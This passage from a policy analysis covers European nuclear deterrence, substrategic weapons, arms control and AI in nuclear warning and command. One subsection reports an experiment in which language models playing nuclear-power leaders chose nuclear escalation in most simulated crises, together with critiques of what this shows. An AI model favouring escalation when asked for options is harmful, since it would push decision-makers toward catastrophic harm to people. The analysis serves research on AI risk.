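Clear signalling to Moscow is harder when each government has its own arrangements. France has held separate nuclear talks with Poland, Sweden, Belgium and the Netherlands, and flew a joint drill with Germany in July. Dolzikova expects these talks to stay largely separate, because Paris does not want to appear to be building a rival to NATO's nuclear system. In a September 2026 RUSI commentary, *Europe Started Talking Nuclear Deterrence. Still Missing*, Aylin Matlé likewise finds little shared understanding of how Europeans would respond together. In *Europeanising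 NATO*, Ellison and Tielemans (2026) think Europe has the weapons it needs but no centre for managing its nuclear relationship with Moscow.

### Whether Britain needs a smaller nuclear weapon

The January paper's most contentious recommendation is that Britain and France make their nuclear forces more flexible in the long term. For Britain, this could include bringing back a substrategic weapon, a kind it gave up after the Cold War. Dolzikova recommends only that Britain consider the idea. In October she called a British air-launched weapon "still an academic discussion".

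The Council on Geostrategy wants Britain to build a substrategic nuclear weapon. It argues that Russia, which has almost 1,500 substrategic warheads, might attack an ally or even use a small nuclear weapon, believing that London would find a strategic response disproportionate. Recent public simulations of nuclear crises suggest that British decision-makers might back down, although the think tank warns that such games are artificial. The Adam Smith Institute's *British Grand Strategy and Hedging in Europe* makes a similar case for a tactical weapon, arguing that Russian leaders might dismiss British nuclear threats when Britain's survival is not at stake.

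Britain could fire a single Trident missile instead, but Russia might mistake it for the start of a full attack, a problem that also arises with America's W76-2. A launch may also reveal the position of the one British submarine on patrol. The Council on Geostrategy raises this danger for a crisis involving both Russia and China. An air-launched weapon would avoid both problems but would be expensive. The Council suggests sharing the cost with allies, which is close to the kind of funding Dolzikova and Kaushal advised against.

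Critics reply that a usable weapon makes nuclear war easier to start. A small weapon could strengthen deterrence and still make a two-sided nuclear war more likely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that, in a war with NATO, there is a 10% chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon while Britain has only Trident, and a 5% chance that Britain would then respond with one. If Britain also had a small weapon, the chance of Russian use might fall to 5%, but the chance of a British nuclear response to it might rise to 50%. The chance that both sides use nuclear weapons would then rise from 0.5% to 2.5%.

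| | Russia uses a nuclear weapon | Britain responds with one | Both use nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trident only | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| With a small weapon | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |

With the new weapon, Russian nuclear use is half as likely, but a two-sided nuclear war is five times as likely. To bring the chance of a two-sided war back to 0.5%, the weapon would have to cut the chance of Russian use to 1%. Supporters can argue that a believable threat might well do that. The disagreement is partly about these probabilities and partly about whether a two-sided nuclear war could stay small, which has never been tested.

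Desmaele and Cooper (2026), in *A hole in the nuclear umbrella*, doubt that it could. They propose that Europe rely on conventional forces to stop an invasion and on long-range missiles to hit airfields, supply hubs and arms factories inside Russia. British and French nuclear weapons would remain a last resort against a nuclear first strike or large-scale nuclear coercion. The two also doubt that new weapons would solve the problem of will. De Gaulle did not believe Washington would trade New York for Paris, and Desmaele and Cooper ask why anyone should believe Britain would trade London for Tallinn. A smaller bomb lowers the stakes of a first response but does not make Estonia more important to a British prime minister.

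Some evidence suggests that Russia takes conventional missiles seriously. RAND's *Evolving Russian perceptions of the British and French nuclear deterrents* finds that Russian military writers continue to stress long-range conventional strike when they discuss NATO's nuclear deterrence. *Shields and Spears* (2026), by the Hague think tank HCSS, also puts conventional forces first and leaves nuclear strategy to London and Paris. It argues that this would ease the escalatory pressure that talk of a Polish or German bomb creates. But its plan includes isolating Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, which Moscow would see as provocative.

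Desmaele and Cooper are too confident that conventional missiles reduce the risk of escalation. The missiles' targets include Russian strike forces, and many Russian launchers can fire either nuclear or conventional weapons. In a February 2026 RUSI commentary, Dolzikova and Kaushal warned that even modest numbers of allied missiles can make Russia feel more vulnerable, because it has to assume they would operate alongside American ones. Russian leaders have objected even to Japan's purchase of 400 Tomahawk cruise missiles, which are clearly aimed at China.

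Conventional strike missiles still look like the better priority. Europe needs them to fight a conventional war whether or not Britain builds a new nuclear weapon, and non-nuclear countries can pay for them openly. Dolzikova takes a similar position but leaves the nuclear option open for later. Putting conventional missiles first would be much less attractive if the United States withdrew its nuclear protection altogether, because Europe would then lack small nuclear weapons to answer Russia's.

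### Relying less on nuclear weapons

RUSI's *Reducing Global Reliance on Nuclear Deterrence* goes further. Lukasz Kulesa, a former director of the programme in which Dolzikova works, wrote it, and its views should not be attributed to her. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace, a Japanese body that seeks a world without nuclear weapons, sponsored the project.

Kulesa accepts that nuclear weapons will continue to deter nuclear attacks for now. He wants governments to use non-nuclear forces to deter other threats, such as chemical weapons or a large conventional invasion. A state could declare that the sole purpose of its nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear use, keep a force that can survive a first strike, and refrain from developing low-yield or short-range weapons. A new British substrategic bomb would go against that last suggestion.

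The best example given of conventional deterrence is from late 2022, when the United States reportedly threatened Russia with "catastrophic consequences" if it used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. Observers broadly understood this to mean an overwhelming conventional response. The example is encouraging but limited, because nobody outside the Kremlin knows how close Russia came to using a weapon, and the United States had a huge nuclear arsenal behind its threat, while Europe alone would not have one of that size.

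Kulesa acknowledges that his proposal has dangers. An opponent that sees powerful conventional missiles arriving may fear a disarming strike, build more nuclear weapons, or allow lower-ranking officers to launch them. He suggests that governments promise, as far as possible, not to attack nuclear command centres, early-warning systems or strategic nuclear forces with conventional weapons. Dolzikova and Kaushal recommend similar restraint for NATO. The earlier example of the bombed radar suggests that both versions would be hard to follow in a war.

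### Risk reduction and arms control

The January paper's last recommendation is to develop ways of reducing risk, make signals clearer, and explore arms control and trust-building measures. Europe can do this and still complicate Moscow's planning if it is clear about what it would defend and which Russian nuclear forces it would leave alone, while keeping Russia unsure exactly how Europe would respond.

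Kulesa lists some practical measures that fit this approach, including reliable crisis communications, briefings on plans for new missiles, and voluntary limits on where countries deploy them. The main obstacle he identifies is that a state that reveals too much about its conventional missiles makes them easier to destroy at the start of a war, so the weapons meant to replace nuclear ones are hard to inspect. He expects limits on missile numbers to be unachievable at least until countries have built up the stocks they think they need.

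Dolzikova and Kaushal called the prospects for arms control "dim" when New START expired. In their view, a lasting agreement would have to take account of China, which American intelligence expects to have 1,500 warheads by 2035. Moscow also wants British and French weapons included in any talks. Because Britain and France keep what they regard as the minimum force, Dolzikova and Kaushal expect them to refuse cuts until Russia and the United States are ready to make their own.

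## AI in nuclear warning and command

Dolzikova has made no known public statement about AI in nuclear warning or command. Other researchers have studied the subject, but she and Kaushal have not connected those researchers' findings to their own work, so any link is an inference.

Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible missile launches, and that AI could improve how they process, check and present the information. According to the European Leadership Network (2025), the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain are all considering AI for nuclear operations, including tasks that could affect a decision to use the weapons. They have ageing equipment to replace, and none of them wants to fall behind the others.

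In 2024 Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks, and they revisit the argument in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026). The effects depend largely on what the software is used to do.

### Finding hidden launchers

A country that hides its missiles on trucks or in submarines can wait out an attack. AI could weaken that protection by sorting satellite images, radar returns and intercepted signals faster than human analysts can. Speed matters because a truck keeps moving after a satellite spots it.

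Suppose, with invented figures, that a launcher drives at 30 kilometres an hour and that one nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within three kilometres. If an hour passes between the sighting and the explosion, the launcher could be anywhere within 30 kilometres. To cover that whole area, the attacker needs at least

(30 ÷ 3)² = 100 warheads.

If AI cuts the hour to 20 minutes, the radius shrinks to ten kilometres and about 11 warheads are enough for each launcher. Destroying 100 launchers would then take roughly 1,100 warheads instead of 10,000, making a previously impossible attack possible, though it would use up most of the deployed American arsenal.

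The missile's flight time limits how far faster software can reduce the number of warheads an attacker needs. If the flight takes 15 minutes, the launcher can drive 7.5 kilometres before the missile arrives, so the attacker still needs about six warheads per launcher. Only redirecting the missiles in flight would reduce that number further. The defender can also use decoys, tunnels and its own AI.

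In their 2025 paper on Russian doctrine, Kaushal and Dolzikova note that the new American fuze frees the most powerful warheads to blanket areas where mobile launchers might be. They also write that mobile strategic missiles usually fire from prepared sites, many of which an adversary probably knows. Faster image analysis would make both problems worse for Russia. Fear of such an attack could affect Russian decisions even if the attack would fail.

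Submarines are harder to find because light and radio waves do not travel far through seawater. AI may be able to pick a faint engine noise out of a recording, but only if a sensor was close enough to record it.

Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told Luisa Rodriguez in a November 2025 interview that AI could make the nuclear world far more dangerous even without undermining deterrence. They expect it to encourage arms races and riskier postures and to leave governments dangerously little time to respond. These effects seem more plausible than a sudden breakthrough that exposes every launcher at once. A government that merely suspects its launchers are visible may send them out earlier in a crisis or plan to fire them sooner.

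SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, points out that AI in conventional forces may matter too. Such AI could even reduce the pressure on Russia to use nuclear weapons early. Kaushal and Dolzikova list planning among the limits on Russia's conventional strikes. In 1991, 300 people planned strikes for the American air campaign against Iraq, whereas Russia is not publicly known to have fired more than 82 missiles at Ukraine in a day. Kaushal and Dolzikova write that better planning could lead Russia to rely more on conventional weapons. Software might provide some of that improvement.

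Targeting software could recommend bombing a radar when nothing in its data shows that the radar is used to detect nuclear missiles. To follow Dolzikova and Kaushal's proposal that it spare certain targets, NATO would then have to write that rule into the software as well as instruct its commanders.

### Advice under time pressure

A decision-support system is software that sorts information or recommends actions for a human who makes the decision. Its supporters hope it will give leaders more time to think. In the earlier example of A and B, the radars detected the missiles at minute 15, checking took three minutes, and B's leader then had until minute 25 to decide. If AI cut the checking to one minute, the leader would have nine minutes instead of seven.

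The software cannot make the missiles rise above the radar's horizon any sooner, so to save more time, officers would have to call the leader based on satellite data alone. The call might then come at minute 3 and leave 22 minutes, but for the first 12 of them the leader would have data from only one kind of sensor. The earlier call would still be an improvement if the leader used the time to wait for the radar, but it would be dangerous if it led to an early order.

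The stakes could be higher for Russia, which might have five minutes of warning and need at least seven to respond. Saving two minutes could therefore determine whether Russia can launch on warning at all, which would give its planners a strong motive to automate. NATO would have reason to worry about such automation because it would make a launch on a false alarm easier.

In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) similarly find that AI can speed up decisions and improve warning and targeting, but also adds vulnerabilities.

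More information can also make a decision worse. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could amplify people's blind spots, speed up spirals of escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. This could happen, for example, through the options that software presents. It can produce a ranked list of strikes in seconds, with targets and expected damage for each. Waiting has no targets to list, so it may look like a failure to decide, even when it is the best choice.

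People also tend to trust a machine that is usually right, which psychologists call automation bias. Its answers are especially hard to challenge when nobody can trace how it reached them. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies this opacity as a key risk of neural networks, the kind of software behind most modern AI. Operators may lack the time or information to object if the network is wrong. Zatsepina's *Waltzing into uncertainty* (2026) uses Russia as a case study to question the assumption that human rationality will ensure restraint once AI has sped up the decision.

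Whether decision support is harmful depends as much on the designers' instructions as on the technology. Designers could instruct a system to list the reasons an alarm might be false, or to show which evidence is still missing.

### Why most alarms would be false

A very accurate warning system can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm, because real attacks are so rare. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that one in 100,000 of the events a system examines is an attack and the rest are harmless, such as space launches, test flights and reflections of sunlight. The system detects 99.9% of attacks and mistakes 0.1% of harmless events for attacks.

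Out of 100,000 events, the system will almost certainly detect the one attack. It will also misread about 100 of the 99,999 harmless events. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore

1 ÷ (1 + 100) ≈ 1%.

An officer who knows only that the system is "99.9% accurate" could easily believe that the chance is 99.9%.

Suppose a second system has the same accuracy but its mistakes have different causes. Of the 100 false alarms, it would repeat only about 0.1 on average, and it would almost certainly confirm the real attack.

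| Evidence | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| One system raises an alarm | 1% |
| A second system agrees but always makes the same mistakes | 1% |
| A second, independent system agrees | 91% |
| A third, independent system agrees | 99.99% |

AI could erode that independence without anyone noticing. If the satellite and radar centres both used software trained on the same simulated attacks, both might mistake the same unusual event for an attack. The leader would then see two warnings that seemed to confirm each other but shared the same source of error. Developers cannot solve this by training on real cases, because there has never been a large nuclear missile attack.

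Requiring two alarms doubles the chance of missing a real attack, from 0.1% to 0.2%. A state with assured retaliation can easily accept that, but one that expects to lose its missiles on the ground may not. This supports Lin's recommendation, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), to judge the risks of AI within a country's whole nuclear posture. The same software is much more dangerous in a country that plans to launch on warning.

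The calculation also changes in a crisis, when leaders may think an attack is more likely. If one event in 100 were an attack, a single alarm would be right 91% of the time. But leaders would have to guess that figure, and frightened people may guess too high.

Better software cannot solve some warning problems. For example, it could not tell an approaching W76-2 from the larger warheads carried on the same type of missile, because the sensors do not record the difference.

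### Language models in simulated crises

Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, studied how AI might behave if it made the decisions itself. In an experiment published in early 2026, he had three language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The experiment comprised 21 simulated crises and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast what its opponent would do and then chose an action.

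Tactical nuclear weapons featured in 20 of the 21 games (95%), and at least one side made strategic nuclear threats in 76%. Payne called the results "sobering" and presented them as a glimpse of "machine psychology".

A guest commentary, AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), describes the models as reaching for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time. That wording is easy to misread. An average game lasted about 16 turns, so if both players acted on every turn, they had some 31 chances to use a nuclear weapon. Assuming for simplicity that the choices were independent, a 9% chance on each occasion would be enough:

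1 − 0.91³¹ ≈ 95%.

Nine per cent is still alarmingly high for a decision of this kind, but it describes a player that usually holds back.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, praise the experiment's design but object to treating it as a wargame. Wargames put people under pressure to find out how and why they make decisions, and the discussion afterwards is an essential part of the evidence. In their view, a game between language models provides data about language models but little evidence of how human leaders would behave.

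The escalation does not surprise Panda and Reddie. Language models learn from published writing, and the classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve. Much less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war after a few explosions. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, and discuss their doubts in private. A model trained on the public record would learn the exaggeration without the doubts. Panda and Reddie admit that this explanation is uncertain. Payne hypothesizes that a common training method, in which people rate a model's answers, contributes to the escalation, and they find this reasonable too.

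They think the technology is better suited to writing scenarios, anticipating players' questions and analysing the notes of human games. They also suggest that strategists should write more about restraint, partly because future models will be trained on it.

Panda and Reddie are right that the experiment cannot predict what a president would do, but it is more relevant to decision support. If a tired staff officer asks a language model for options, it matters whether the model tends to favour escalation, whatever the cause. However, Payne tested only models playing leaders in a game, and a model assisting a staff would have different instructions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, so his percentages may not apply to the systems in use now.

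The same objection applies to simulations that seem to agree with human experts. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes hundreds of simulated crises in which nuclear first use tended to occur when a side faced defeat in a regional war, well before its national survival was at stake. That fits Dolzikova and Fayet's concern that Russia might use a nuclear weapon to save an army that NATO was about to overrun. But the model behind the simulations may have learned this pattern from the same strategic literature, so the agreement adds only a little support for their concern.

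### Threats that nobody can call off

Some governments might see an advantage in giving up human control. A leader who threatens nuclear war over a small territory may be bluffing, since carrying out the threat could be suicidal. If a machine will launch automatically, the leader cannot back down, and an opponent has more reason to believe the threat.

In survey experiments for *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) asked British members of Parliament and members of the public to consider a Russian invasion of Estonia. Respondents found Russian nuclear threats more credible when an automated system backed them, and were more willing to give way.

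A survey cannot reproduce the pressure of a real crisis. Its respondents also had no reason to doubt the description of the system, but a real British government would have to decide whether Moscow had given up control or kept a hidden off switch. Moscow would have strong reason to keep one, because with the invented figures above, a machine that launched on every alarm would respond to about 100 harmless events for each real attack.

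The nearest real example is Perimeter, Russia's backup launch system, nicknamed "Dead Hand" in the West. Former Soviet officers have described it as semi-automatic, with a small crew in a bunker still making the final decision. Kaushal and Dolzikova argue that Russia may be losing its small nuclear options, though they do not suggest that it plans to automate its threats. A country in that position needs another way to make its threats to use larger nuclear options believable. Automation would be reckless, but Schwartz and Horowitz's results suggest that it might work well enough to tempt a government.

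### What human control requires

In a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Britain, France and the United States promised to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and advice as well as the launch itself. In its defence AI strategy of the same year, Britain made a narrower pledge to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control at all times, however it uses AI in its strategic systems.

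China moved closer to this position in November 2024, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch (Shanahan 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). Russia was not a party to either commitment. By June 2025, according to SIPRI, just over half of the nuclear-armed states had explicitly said they intended to keep human control.

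Keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before a system carries it out, technically satisfies most of these promises but may achieve very little. If software detects the attack, classifies it as real, selects the response and leaves a president 30 seconds to approve it, the president's approval is close to a formality.

A person also needs information beyond the warning itself, as a Soviet false alarm shows. In September 1983 a satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a malfunction. He thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles, and the ground radars showed nothing. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had set off the alarm.

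Petrov had a few minutes to think, a separate set of sensors to consult, and enough freedom to reject the system's warning. AI could take away any of these. Faster procedures might leave no time to think, and software shared between satellites and radar might produce the same error in both. The freedom to reject a warning is the hardest to protect, because an officer who overrides a correct warning could be responsible for the country's destruction, while one who follows a false warning can say that the system recommended it. Petrov was reprimanded even though he was right, officially for failing to keep up his log.

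The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every country with nuclear weapons to conduct new fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. A fail-safe review looks for ways a mistake, a false warning or an unauthorised person could cause a launch. The organisation's page *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, updated in September 2026, says that AI is already entering nuclear systems without frameworks for managing the consequences.

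Such a review could test human control directly. Examiners could feed a false attack into a training system and count how many crews reject it, then repeat the exercise with less time or with a confident recommendation from the software. If crews approve nearly every false alarm, human control provides almost no protection. Examiners could also check whether supposedly independent sensors rely on the same model or training data.

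The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for cooperative agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. These would be more valuable than separate national reviews because they would give each side some assurance of the other's restraint, but they would also be much harder to achieve. Lin stresses the difficulty of verifying international agreements in this area. Software is harder to verify than a count of missiles because it can change overnight, and a government that opened its warning system to a rival would show the rival how to deceive it. A national fail-safe review does not require such trust, so governments could begin one now, although their rivals would be unable to verify the results.
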